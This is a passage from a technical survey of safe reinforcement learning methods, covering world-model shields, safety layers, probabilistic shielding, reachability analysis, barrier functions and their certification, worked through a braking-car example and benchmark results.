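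The shield samples several continuations of the game inside this world model and estimates the probability that the agent stays safe for a fixed number of steps. If the probability is too low, a backup policy that has learned to minimise expected cost takes over. The shield needs no simulator when the agent chooses an action, and it takes little enough computation to use throughout training.

Errors accumulate in a learned model's predictions, so the imagined runs have to be short. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore add safety critics, networks that estimate the cost still to come after an imagined run ends. In their example, a robot steps onto a conveyor belt that leads to a pool of acid. Looking two steps ahead does not reveal the danger, but a critic can learn that being on the belt leads to high cost. Critics can thus detect irrecoverable states that a bounded search misses, but they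 rely on a learned estimate.

The paper gives a formula for the number of imagined runs. To estimate the probability of staying safe to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, the shield needs at least

m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 738. But the proof assumes that the runs come from the true game. Goodall and Belardinelli leave to future work a bound that includes the difference between the game and the learned model.

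The main risk here is that the world model may differ from the real emulator. In a deterministic game with a deterministic agent, a single run in the real emulator would show whether a violation occurs. Sampling 738 runs from a world model reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct errors in the model. If the model's training data never showed an enemy firing from a certain position, all 738 runs may leave out the shot. Approximate shielding therefore lacks the certainty of Giacobbe and colleagues' bounded search. In preliminary experiments on a small set of Atari games, it still greatly reduced the rate of violations, and in some cases the agent also learned faster.

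### Correcting an action with a linear model

When actions are continuous, a shield can change an action slightly instead of rejecting it. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, do this for deterministic systems with dynamics s' = f(s, a). They don't learn f itself. They learn only how an action changes a safety signal c, such as a temperature or a position, which must not exceed a limit C. Their model for one time step is

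c(s') ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a,

where a neural network computes the vector g(s) from the state. The prediction is linear in the action, so a formula gives the smallest correction that meets the limit:

a* = a − λg(s), with λ = max(0, (c(s) + g(s) · a − C) / (g(s) · g(s))).

For example, suppose a ball is at position 0.85, its limit is 0.9, and the action sets its velocity. If g = 0.1 and the agent proposes a velocity of 1, the model predicts a position of 0.95. The formula gives λ = 5 and reduces the velocity to 0.5, which brings the ball to 0.9. The calculation takes almost no time, and the agent can learn with the correction in place. With several constraints, the formula is exact only if at most one of them requires a correction at a time.

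The braking car shows two limitations. First, the model has no term for changes that occur whatever the agent does. If the action is zero, it predicts that the signal stays the same, although a car coasting at 4 m/s gets 0.4 m closer to the wall at each step. Second, the correction looks only one step ahead, so adding such a term would not be enough. At 0.35 m from the wall, the corrected model would predict that coasting leads to a crash, but avoiding it would require braking at 10 m/s², and the brakes deliver only 2 m/s².

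Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that actions can have long-term effects, and they leave a margin in front of each boundary to allow for inertia. For the car, that margin would have to cover the unknown braking distance, which is 4 m at a speed of 4 m/s.

Their experiments cover two tasks in which the agent sets a ball's velocity and two in which it controls a spaceship's thrust. In one of the spaceship tasks, the walls were 1 unit apart and the margin was 0.05. They ran an evaluation episode after every training episode and repeated each task ten times. With the safety layer, no evaluation episode ended in a violation. When they instead penalised the agent for approaching the walls, there were many violations at all six penalty-zone distances they tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

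These results are strong for the four tasks, but no theorem bounds the error of g, and hence the chance of a violation. Low average error isn't a reliable sign of safety. When Dalal and colleagues collected training data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the model predicted more accurately on average, but the safety layer worked less well. The data also came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and each episode stopped if the agent broke a constraint. On a real machine, somebody would have to prevent those violations, for example with a backup controller that takes over before the agent reaches the true limit.

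### When a shield may allow some risk

In a random environment, banning every action that could ever lead to a violation may leave the agent with almost no allowed actions. Heck and colleagues found that, in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a classical shield allowed only 2% of the choices made by an agent trained purely for reward. A shield can instead limit the probability of a violation, but it then cannot always keep both of the properties it has when the limit is zero.

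Heck and colleagues prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the overall probability of a violation, there are environments in which no shield can both guarantee safety and never interfere with a safe agent. Their proof uses an example of the following kind. An agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and in either room it can act safely or take an action that certainly causes a violation. If the limit is 50%, an agent can take the harmful action in one of the rooms and stay within the limit, but not in both. A shield that observes the agent in one room has no information about what it would have done in the other. If the shield blocks the harmful action in either room, it interferes with an agent that takes the action only in that room and is therefore within the limit. If it allows the action in both rooms, it can let through an agent that always causes a violation.

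The dilemma does not arise if the environment and the policy are deterministic and the start is fixed, because only one run is possible. It still arises in a deterministic environment if the agent tosses a coin to choose the room.

Heck and colleagues propose shields that use the history of each run to allow as many choices as possible without exceeding the limit. In the corridor, such a shield allowed about 20% of the reward-seeking agent's choices when the limit was 10%, and over 90% when it was 20%. On a power-management task with a limit of 1%, a simpler shield that evaluated each action separately left the agent with a 47.9% probability of violation. All these shields require a known model, so these difficulties would remain even if the black-box problem were solved.

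*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds risk budgets to the information the agent gives the shield. A state's budget is the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from that state. Along with its action, the agent declares a budget for each possible next state. The expected value of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and no budget may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from its state. In the example with two rooms, an agent with a budget of 50% can assign 100% to the first room and 0% to the second. The shield then restricts actions in each room according to that room's budget. This method also requires knowing the parts of the dynamics that affect safety.

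### Intervals around unknown probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the budget method to unknown dynamics. They sample every state-action pair many times in a simulator, count how often each next state occurs, and use the counts to calculate an interval for each transition probability. For every action, the shield requires the expected budget to fit even under the worst combination of probabilities within these intervals.

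The shield is therefore safe for every model inside the intervals. If each interval misses the true probability with a chance of at most τ, and there are ψ possible transitions, all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ. With that confidence, the agent stays within the chosen limit on violations during and after training. Sampling happens before the shield exists, so it needs a simulator in which violations do no harm.

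In three simulated environments, each in two versions, the robust shields kept the measured probability of safe behaviour above the required level. A comparison shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often failed to do so with small or moderate samples. With very few samples, the robust method sometimes could not build a shield because the worst case was too dangerous. The safety measurements used 15 evaluation episodes for each of three repetitions, which is too few to test a strict limit because a failure rate of 6% could plausibly produce no violations in 45 episodes.

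If f is deterministic and the full state is visible, these intervals add only caution. For example, suppose a table has 100 states and 4 actions, the overall confidence is 95%, and one state-action pair has led to the same next state in every test. After 1,000 tests of that pair, the interval still allows a 1.4% chance of a different outcome. After 20,000 it allows 0.07%, which can add up to about 7% over an episode of 100 steps. The method cannot certify a hard constraint, because counting outcomes cannot rule out a transition that has not yet occurred.

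The paper describes the common remedy of assuming that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. If the lower ends of the intervals for the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 − p_min, no other outcome is possible. In a deterministic environment p_min is 1, so the sum only has to exceed zero. Testing each state-action pair once is then enough to build a table that a classical shield can use.

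Intervals can still be useful when hidden state makes the environment look random, but the theorem assumes that repeated samples of a state-action pair come from one fixed distribution. If a car's sensor shows distance but not speed, samples collected at low speed are poor evidence of what happens at the same distance at high speed. More of these samples would narrow the intervals without making them correct at high speed.

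### A budget based on learned costs

Sampling every state-action pair is impossible when the state is continuous. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents ProSh, a shield that still uses a budget but learns no model of the transitions. A critic estimates the lowest expected cost the agent can still achieve after each action. If the expected cost of the agent's intended choice exceeds its remaining budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to get back within the budget.

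The guarantee depends on the critic's largest error over all state-action pairs, Δ. For an agent that starts with a sufficient budget x₀, the paper's first theorem limits the expected discounted cost to

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which is as large as the whole budget in four of the paper's six experiments. Nobody can measure Δ in a continuous black box, because the largest error may occur at a pair that the agent has never tried.

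The paper proves that, in a deterministic environment, restricting the agent to shielded policies does not exclude the highest-reward policy within the limit, apart from an allowance for the critic's error. Each action leads to only one next state, so the agent doesn't have to divide its budget between several. For random environments, the paper suggests learning how to divide the budget but gives no corresponding result.

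ProSh limits expected cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process, so it does not enforce a hard constraint even with a perfect critic. In the paper's introductory example, the environment is deterministic and the best permitted policy takes the costly path in half of its episodes.

In two simulated running tasks, ProSh kept its cost below the limit throughout training in three repetitions. In two tasks of circling inside a boundary, its cost stayed below the limit after a short initial period. ProSh was less reliable in two versions of a task where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Its average cost stayed below the limit in both, but the paper still classes it as unsafe in one, and in the other the variation between repetitions extended above the limit. One competing method, PPO-Saute, was safe in both versions but earned almost no reward.

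### Reachable sets from recorded data

A limit on expected cost is little help to a robot that must not hit an obstacle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) uses recorded data to calculate a set containing every state the robot could reach while following a plan. Its safety layer accepts the plan only if this set avoids all obstacles and the robot ends at rest.

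Each set is a zonotope, a convex shape that consists of a centre plus any combination of certain fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. To predict the next set, the method does the following:

1. Fit a linear model to the recorded transitions, centred on the current state and action.
2. Apply this model to the current set.
3. Enlarge the result by the largest errors of the linear model on the recorded data.
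4. Enlarge it again to allow for noise and for how much the dynamics could vary between recorded points.

The sets grow along the plan because each step adds to the uncertainty. Suppose each step adds 1 cm of uncertainty to the car's position and 0.02 m/s to its speed. After 20 steps of braking, the car's position is uncertain by 58 cm, so it has to start braking about 4.6 m from the wall instead of 4 m.

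If a plan fails the check, the layer adjusts the plan's actions to move the sets away from the obstacles. If the layer finds no safe plan in time, the robot continues with its previous safe plan. The proof uses induction, as in model predictive shielding. The robot starts at rest in a safe place, and at every later step it has either a new safe plan or the rest of an old one.

The guarantee requires several assumptions:

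- The noise stays within a known zonotope.
- The dynamics are twice differentiable, with a known upper bound on their Lipschitz constant.
- Every possible state-action pair lies within a known distance of a recorded one.
- The robot can brake to a stop within a known number of steps and then remain at rest.
- The obstacles do not move, and the robot perceives them accurately.
- The robot behaves in the same way wherever it is.

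The last assumption makes it possible to collect the data where there is nothing to hit and then use them among obstacles. Determinism causes no difficulty either, because without noise one of the enlargements disappears and the sets become smaller. The proofs for the Gaussian-process methods from 2026, in contrast, require noise.

Selim and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated robots, using 500 recorded time steps for each. They compared it with Dalal and colleagues' linear correction, with an agent that had no safety layer, and with two other safe-learning methods, RTS and SAILR. RTS also calculates reachable sets but chooses from a limited family of plans, while SAILR learns when to intervene. The collision rates were:

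| Method | Wheeled robot | Quadrotor | Point mass | Hexarotor in wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim and colleagues' layer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RTS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Dalal and colleagues' correction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| SAILR | 7.3% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 14% |
| No safety layer | 48% | 59% | 11.4% | 63% |

The layer was also less restrictive than the linear correction. The wheeled robot reached its goal in 57% of runs with the layer and 53% with the linear correction, and the quadrotor did so in 76% with the layer and 59% with the linear correction. Choosing an action took 50 to 60 milliseconds on average for these two robots, which acted every 100 milliseconds.

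The experiments do not establish that the theorem's assumptions held. Selim and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant from the recorded data, which cannot confirm the upper bound that the proof needs. Coverage is also doubtful, because the data for the point mass have to cover two components of velocity and two of acceleration, and a grid with only five values of each would need 625 points. Selim and colleagues report that 500 time steps were sufficient in practice, and they leave how much data the guarantee requires to future work.

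The data must also match the robot's operating conditions. Selim and colleagues recorded the hexarotor's data in the same steady wind it later flew in. A stronger wind could carry the hexarotor outside the calculated sets, and the layer does not update its safety data during operation.

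## Barrier functions evaluated by querying the environment

The shields described so far look ahead at every decision. With a barrier function, this is done in advance. The function gives each state a number whose sign shows whether the state is in a region the system can always stay in, so the controller only has to check how the next action changes that number.

For the braking car, φ = v²/4 − d is such a function. It is zero or negative exactly when the car still has room to stop. In continuous time, distance changes at the rate −v and speed at the rate a, so φ changes at the rate

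φ̇ = v(1 + a/2).

When φ reaches zero, it must not rise, so the car must brake fully (a = −2). A smoother rule requires φ̇ ≤ −λφ for some positive λ, so the car starts braking earlier. With λ = 1 and a speed of 4 m/s, the car may accelerate at up to 1 m/s² when it is 10 m from the wall. At 5 m it must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more, and at 4 m it must brake fully.

### Replacing the equations with queries

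Calculating φ̇ took the car's equations of motion. The usual method assumes that these have the control-affine form ẋ = f₀(x) + g(x)u, in which the control u enters linearly. The chain rule then gives

φ̇ = ∇φ · f₀(x) + ∇φ · g(x)u.

This is linear in u, so the safe actions, those satisfying φ̇ ≤ −λφ, form a half-space. Finding the safe action closest to the agent's proposal is then a small quadratic program, which is quick to solve. In a black box, f₀ and g are unknown, so the boundary of the half-space cannot be calculated. If u does not enter the dynamics linearly, the boundary may also be curved, or the safe actions may form several separate regions.

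The implicit safe set algorithm of Zhao and colleagues tries each action in the simulator instead. An action a passes in state s if

φ(f(s, a)) ≤ max{φ(s) − η, 0}.

One query gives the next state, from which φ is simple to calculate. If φ was zero or negative before the step, it must stay zero or negative. If it was positive, it must fall by at least η or to zero. This check needs no derivatives and is exact in a deterministic simulator. The algorithm then returns the simulator to its state before the query, so it must be able to save and restore that state at every decision.

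The test is useless in a state where no action passes. This happens if φ measures only distance, because braking hardly changes the car's distance within one step. Zhao and colleagues picked an unsafe state at random in one of their simulations and found that no action lowered a distance-based φ there. φ therefore has to take speed into account, and someone has to choose it without seeing the equations.

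### The safety index and its design rule

Zhao and colleagues solve this problem for one family of tasks, in which a robot moves in a plane and must avoid obstacles. They call their barrier function a safety index. For obstacle i it is

φᵢ = σ + (d_min)ⁿ − (dᵢ)ⁿ − kḋᵢ,

where dᵢ is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, and ḋᵢ is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the robot approaches. The number σ is a small positive margin. The index for the whole scene is the largest φᵢ. Its speed term, kḋᵢ, lets the control act on the index directly, so the index has relative degree one although distance has relative degree two.

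With η = 0, the design rule for k, n and σ is

n(σ + (d_min)ⁿ + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min / v_max,

where v_max is the highest speed relative to an obstacle and a_min, a negative number, is the strongest braking. The rule comes from the worst case, in which the robot drives straight at an obstacle at top speed. If full braking keeps the index from rising there, some action does so in every other state too.

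With n = 1, the rule reduces to k ≥ v_max/(−a_min). A car with a top speed of 4 m/s and brakes of 2 m/s² therefore needs k of at least 2. For a wall, with k = 2, d_min = 0 and σ close to zero, the index is 2v − d. At 4 m/s, the car must then be at least 8 m from the wall, although it can stop within 4 m.

The excess grows with the car's top speed. A top speed of 30 m/s requires k = 15, which makes the required distance 60 m even when the car is moving at only 4 m/s. This happens because the index's required distance grows in proportion to speed, while the true braking distance grows with the square of speed, so k has to be large enough for the highest speed.

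A larger n does not help here. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of their later paper on the algorithm, explain that raising n makes the index stricter near an obstacle and more permissive far away, but usually also requires a larger k. For the car with a top speed of 4 m/s, n = 2 requires k = 64 and a distance of 16 m. The formula can reproduce the true boundary with n = 1/2 and k = 1/2, since v/2 − √d is zero exactly when d = v²/4. But the proof of the design rule works only for n of at least 1. It requires every state, including those past the boundary, to have an action that keeps the index from rising, and with n = 1/2 the braking needed past the boundary grows without limit as the car nears the wall.

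### Finding the nearest safe action

If the agent's proposed action passes the test, the robot takes it. Otherwise the algorithm searches for a replacement:

1. Starting from the proposal, choose several random directions in the space of actions.
2. Move outwards in each direction, doubling the step each time and querying the simulator at every stop. Drop a direction if it leaves the permitted range.
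3. When an action passes, bisect between it and the last action that failed until the gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance. Keep the passing end.
4. Of the actions found, take the one closest to the proposal.
5. If no direction led to a safe action, query a grid of actions, refining it until one passes, and then search between that action and the proposal.

Suppose the car is 8.3 m from the wall at 4 m/s, the index is 2v − d, and the agent proposes coasting. The index is −0.3 now and would be 0.1 after coasting, so the proposal fails. The search tries braking at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 m/s², and the last of these passes. Bisection then tries 0.5, which passes, and 0.4 and 0.45, which fail. After seven queries, the car brakes at 0.5 m/s², slightly above the exact limit of 0.49.

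### The invariance theorem and its assumptions

By the theorem, if the robot starts outside the forbidden distance with φ ≤ 0, both conditions hold forever. The proof shows that the design rule ensures a passing action exists in every state, that the search finds one after finitely many queries, and that taking it keeps φ at or below zero. The condition φ ≤ 0 is not enough by itself, because a robot that is already too close but moving away quickly also satisfies it. The σ term keeps a robot that starts outside the forbidden distance from entering it, because a robot at exactly the minimum distance with φ ≤ 0 must be moving away at a speed of at least σ/k.

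The theorem assumes that:

- The task is collision avoidance in a plane, with the robot and the obstacles treated as circles.
- Speed, acceleration and turning rate relative to an obstacle are bounded, and the robot can achieve every combination of acceleration and turning rate within the bounds.
- The time step tends to zero.
- At most one obstacle is critical at a time, meaning that its φᵢ is zero or more.

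Zhao and colleagues call these assumptions easy to meet, but the last one seems harder than that. A cautious index makes obstacles critical from far away, so a robot heading for a gap between two pillars may easily have two critical obstacles at once. An action that is safe with respect to one pillar may then be unsafe with respect to the other.

The assumption about acceleration also means that the method requires some knowledge of the dynamics: not a formula for f, but the car's top speed and the strength of its brakes. On the wet road from the first section, where the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², no action passes the test when the car is 8 m from the wall at 4 m/s, and the proof fails. The car would still stop in time if it braked fully, because 8 m is enough for any brakes of at least 1 m/s². The conservative straight line therefore gives some protection against a wrong assumption in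 this case.

Zhao, Li and colleagues also state that they do not analyse how accurate the simulator is. If the simulator differs from the robot, a query result that is exact for the simulator may be wrong for the robot.

### Time steps that are not negligible

Simulators advance in time steps longer than zero, so choosing actions as if the step were almost zero can fail. In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) show this with a robot that must turn away from an obstacle ahead of it. The simulation used steps of 0.01. When they chose actions as if the step were 0.00001, the safety index jumped to a large positive value after about 50 steps. When they tested actions over the real step, the index fell steadily to below zero.

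Their new design rule fixes n = 1 and has two conditions. The margin σ must exceed the largest distance the robot can lose in one step. And k must satisfy

(η₀/dt + v_max)/k ≤ min{−a_min, a_max},

where dt is the time step, a_max is the strongest acceleration, and η₀ sets how fast a positive index has to fall. For the car, assume that it can accelerate as hard as it brakes, and let η₀ = 0.1. Then σ must be more than 0.4 m and k at least 2.5, so the index demands over 10.4 m at 4 m/s.

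The extended theorem also covers robots that start in an unsafe state, and guarantees that they reach the safe set in finite time. This guarantee could fail if a robot circled an obstacle at a constant distance, so an extra rule forces such a robot to speed up or slow down, and then to turn. In 20 trials, robots with this rule returned to safety within 100 steps. The theorem still requires a limit on the time step, and its condition on obstacles is stricter than before, since no second obstacle may be within one step of becoming critical.

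A learned model can replace the simulator. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) uses the same kind of search with a Gaussian process and proves that if φ ≤ 0 now, then φ ≤ 0 after the next step with probability 1 − δ. The guarantee applies to each step separately, so the risk accumulates over an episode.

### Results in Safety Gym

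Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm in Safety Gym, a set of benchmark tasks that runs on the MuJoCo simulator. A small robot with two controls had to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding hazards (circles on the ground) or solid pillars. The eight versions of the task had one or four obstacles of size 0.05 or 0.15.

The shielded agent learned with PPO. The baselines were unshielded PPO, the linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, and two algorithms that limit expected cost, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, both with a limit of zero. With the implicit safe set algorithm, the cost was zero throughout training in all eight versions, over five repetitions. The table gives the other methods' average cost per episode at the end of training and the shielded agent's reward, all relative to unshielded PPO.

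| Task | Cost: PPO-Lagrangian | Cost: CPO | Cost: linear safety layer | Reward: implicit safe set algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 small hazard | 1.59 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Goal, 4 small hazards | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Goal, 1 large hazard | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Goal, 4 large hazards | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Goal, 1 pillar | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Goal, 4 pillars | 0.11 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
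| Push, 1 large hazard | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Push, 4 large hazards | 0.63 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.73 |

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO still incurred costs when the cost limit was zero, because they learn about a constraint by violating it. With a single small hazard, which the robot rarely meets, they did no better than PPO. The linear safety layer barely reduced the cost in most versions, although it had prevented every violation in Dalal and colleagues' own tasks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its linear model, which becomes inaccurate in MuJoCo, and to cases where a safe correction may not exist.

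On average, the shielded agent earned 95% of the reward that the three other safe methods earned, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The algorithm also achieved zero violations and the highest reward on a four-legged robot with 12 controls.

These results are impressive, but they do not test the theorem closely. The simulator's time step was not negligible, yet the experiments used η = 0, as in the rule for continuous time. The value of k was 0.375 for small obstacles and 0.5 for large ones, although with n = 1 the rule depends only on speed and braking. Most importantly, the shield queried the same simulator the robot was moving in, so its predictions were perfect.

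The queries are also slow, taking about 98% of the algorithm's computing time. Without parallel processing, finding a safe action took an average of 0.08 seconds for the small robot with 10 search directions and 0.46 seconds for the four-legged robot with 20. Using fewer directions saves time but finds worse replacement actions. With 3 directions, the small robot's reward fell to 74% of its reward with 10. The searches in different directions are independent, so they can run in parallel.

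### Learning the barrier function

The design rule covers circles moving in a plane. For other systems, one can train a neural network to act as the barrier function. Qin, Sun and Fan (2022), in *SABLAS*, train a barrier function h and a controller together. They use the opposite sign, so h ≥ 0 means safe, and there are three conditions:

- h ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- h < 0 in every dangerous state.
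- ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0 wherever h ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The third condition prevents h from falling once it reaches zero. The training loss sums how far the sampled states are from meeting these conditions and adds a penalty for departing from an existing controller that steers toward the goal without accounting for safety.

To improve the controller, training needs to know how a small change in the action would change h at the next state. A black-box simulator returns the next state but not this derivative. Qin and colleagues therefore fit a rough, differentiable model to simulator data and combine the two:

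s̄ = s_model + [s_real − s_model].

The training software treats the bracket as a constant, so the derivative of s̄ comes only from the rough model. The value of s̄ is exactly the simulator's next state, so the only error in the loss comes from estimating ḣ over a short time step.

Suppose the model underestimates the car's braking force by a quarter. Training then underestimates the benefit of braking harder, but it still pushes the controller towards braking and measures the result on the real simulator. If the model instead predicted that braking speeds the car up, training would push the controller away from braking and the loss would rise.

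Qin and colleagues tested SABLAS on a drone in a city with 1,024 other drones and on a ship in a valley with 32 other ships. The other vehicles stood still during training but moved in half of the test settings. SABLAS had safety and goal-reaching rates close to 100%. The three comparison methods, which limit expected cost, tended to brake near other vehicles and run out of time. SABLAS used a million training samples, plus up to 100,000 for the rough model, while the comparison methods used ten million. Some of this advantage may come from the existing controller, since the comparison methods had to learn the way to the goal from a reward.

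The relative safety rate is the percentage by which the new controller reduces the time spent in dangerous states, compared with the existing one. If the existing controller spends 90% of the time outside those states and the new one 99.8%, the rate is 98%. The new controller still spends two steps in every thousand in danger, which could mean a collision for a drone.

### Learning the worst future margin

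Another approach learns how close the system will come to a violation. Let g(s) be the current safety margin, such as the distance to the wall, with negative values for violations. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur, starting from s, if the best possible actions follow. In a deterministic environment it satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = min{g(s), max V(f(s, a))},

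where the maximum runs over all actions a. The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one after the next step. For the car approaching the wall, V = d − v²/4, because full braking is the best it can do and stops it at that distance.

The states with V ≥ 0 are exactly those from which the system can stay safe forever. V is also a barrier function, because the equation implies that some action always keeps V from falling. Control engineers call this approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and traditionally compute V from the equations of motion. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent can instead learn V from observed transitions, as it would an ordinary critic. The agent in *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses such a critic to determine where it can stay safe. It maximises reward in those states and minimises the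 worst future violation elsewhere.

The equation has more than one solution. Any constant below the smallest possible margin satisfies it, just as marking every action unsafe satisfied the barrier-learner's equation. Repeated updates may therefore settle on a wrong answer. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Fisac and colleagues introduced a discount factor γ in 2019 to make learning possible. Without randomness or disturbances, their equation is

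V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max V(f(s, a))}.

Each update now shrinks the difference between any two candidate functions by at least the factor γ, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves this for a similar equation, which approaches the undiscounted one as γ tends to 1.

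For any γ below 1, however, the solution overestimates the worst margin ahead because it mixes in the current margin, which is never smaller. Even a perfectly learned value can therefore label irrecoverable states as safe. With γ = 0.99, the car's discounted value at 4 m/s is positive down to about 3.73 m from the wall, but a car at that distance would hit the wall at about 1 m/s even under full braking. With γ = 0.999, the boundary is at 3.97 m, only 3 cm too close to the wall, but convergence is slower.

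*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) removes this kind of error by changing the equation. Its update rule has a single solution, which equals the corresponding reachability value. In numerical experiments, the learned boundaries agreed closely with those computed from the equations. The target of learning is therefore correct, but this does not show that a particular trained network has reached it.

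### Why a low training loss is not a proof

A training loss of zero means that the conditions hold at the sampled states, but they may fail at states between them. Suppose the samples at 4 m/s include a car at 3.5 m, labelled unsafe, and one at 4.5 m, labelled safe. A barrier function that changes sign at 3.8 m fits both samples, but it classifies a car at 3.9 m as safe even though that car can no longer stop.

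More samples make such errors rarer. If the states encountered in use come from the same distribution as those in training, there are statistical bounds on how often the conditions fail. But an agent that maximises reward doesn't visit states at random. If a shortcut leads through a region that the barrier function wrongly classifies as safe, the agent has an incentive to find it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may occasionally fail in testing even when the loss is zero, and *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a wide literature on learned barrier functions that does not formally verify them.

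With a learned φ, running the one-query simulator test before each action still ensures that the next state has φ ≤ 0, but it does not ensure that any action will pass the test from that state. If the search finds no passing action, the system may already be in a state from which it cannot avoid a safety violation.

### Certifying a learned barrier function

Closing the gap between samples takes an assumption about how fast things can change. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use Lipschitz constants for this. They take a trained barrier function h, with h ≤ 0 meaning safe, and a fixed controller, so that each state x has one next state f(x). At every sampled state x̄, they check that

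h(f(x̄)) ≤ (1 − α)h(x̄) − δ,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and δ is some slack. Now take any untested state x within a distance ε of x̄. Its next state is within L_f·ε of the tested one, and h differs between the two by at most L_h·L_f·ε, where L_f and L_h are the Lipschitz constants of f and h. If h(x̄) = −m, then h(f(x)) is certain to be zero or less when

ε ≤ (δ + (1 − α)m) / (L_h·L_f).

If every state in the safe set is that close to a tested one, the whole set is invariant. The samples must be densest near the boundary, where m is close to zero, and can be sparser further inside. Mulagaleti and Del Prete therefore divide the set into layers and choose a separate density for each. On a system with two state variables, this reduced the number of samples from 2.1 million to 112,000, and the check took six seconds. The test also limited how far h could rise towards zero in one step. With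 a tighter limit, layering reduced the number of samples from 2.8 million to 274,000.

The slack δ has a price. On the edge of the car's largest safe set, full braking leaves the spare distance unchanged, so δ and m are both zero and no grid is fine enough. A set that samples can certify has to be one where the controller pushes the system back inside from the edge. (For a car parked on the edge, that would take a reverse gear.)

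A full grid becomes unaffordable as the number of dimensions grows. The alternative is to test random states and accept a small chance of being wrong. If N states drawn uniformly from a layer all pass, then with confidence 1 − θ the share of its volume that would fail is at most

7 ln(2/θ) / (3(N − 1)).

For 100,000 samples and 99% confidence, this is about 0.012%. The environment is deterministic, so all the uncertainty comes from the choice of test states.

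A small volume of failing states could still lie on the agent's path. Mulagaleti and Del Prete rule this out by combining the two arguments. A region of limited volume can only contain a ball of limited size, so every failing state has a passing state nearby. If the passing state is near enough, the Lipschitz bound also covers the failing one. This works well in two dimensions, where a disc with 0.012% of the area has 1.1% of the radius, but in 12 dimensions a ball with that fraction of the volume has 47% of the radius. The number of samples needed therefore still grows exponentially with the dimension.

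Both versions require upper bounds on L_h and L_f. Established methods can bound L_h because it is a property of the trained network, whose weights are available. L_f is a property of the black box. Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimate it from pairs of sampled states, which gives only a lower bound, so the certificate is strong evidence rather than a proof.

*Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* finds the part of a learned safe set that is invariant. It assumes that the barrier function is a shallow neural network, that the dynamics are also a neural network, and that both use piecewise linear units. Applying it to a black box requires first training a network to imitate the environment, and the result is then guaranteed only for that network.

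*Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) certifies that a system is stable, meaning that it settles at a resting point, by finding a function that keeps decreasing along every path towards that point. The method queries the true system and assumes that its Lipschitz constants are known. It approximates the function's rate of decrease directly instead of approximating the dynamics, and in the best case it needs less than 0.01% of the samples that an earlier black-box method used. Its error bounds are certain rather than statistical. The states where the function lies below a fixed level form an invariant set, as long as the certificate covers all of them. Such a certificate could therefore supply the safe set around a resting state that Bastani's shield needs, and that Bastani had to compute from the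 cart's equations of motion.

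## Policies forced to be affine near the constraint

Certifying a learned barrier function takes many samples because a neural network can bend between any two of them. POLICEd RL, a method from Bouvier and colleagues, prevents the policy from bending in a region next to the forbidden states by forcing it to be affine (linear plus a constant) there. An affine function that is negative at every corner of a box is negative throughout the box, so a few tests at the corners can replace endless tests inside it.

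POLICEd RL trains a policy to satisfy a hard constraint in a deterministic black-box environment. Once trained, the policy runs without a separate safety check, whereas the implicit safe set algorithm queries a simulator before every action.

### Making a network exactly affine

*POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) provides the tool for this. It uses the fact that many neural networks are already affine in pieces. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias to each, and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In any region of input space where no ReLU's input changes sign, each ReLU either always passes its input on or always outputs zero, so the whole network is affine there.

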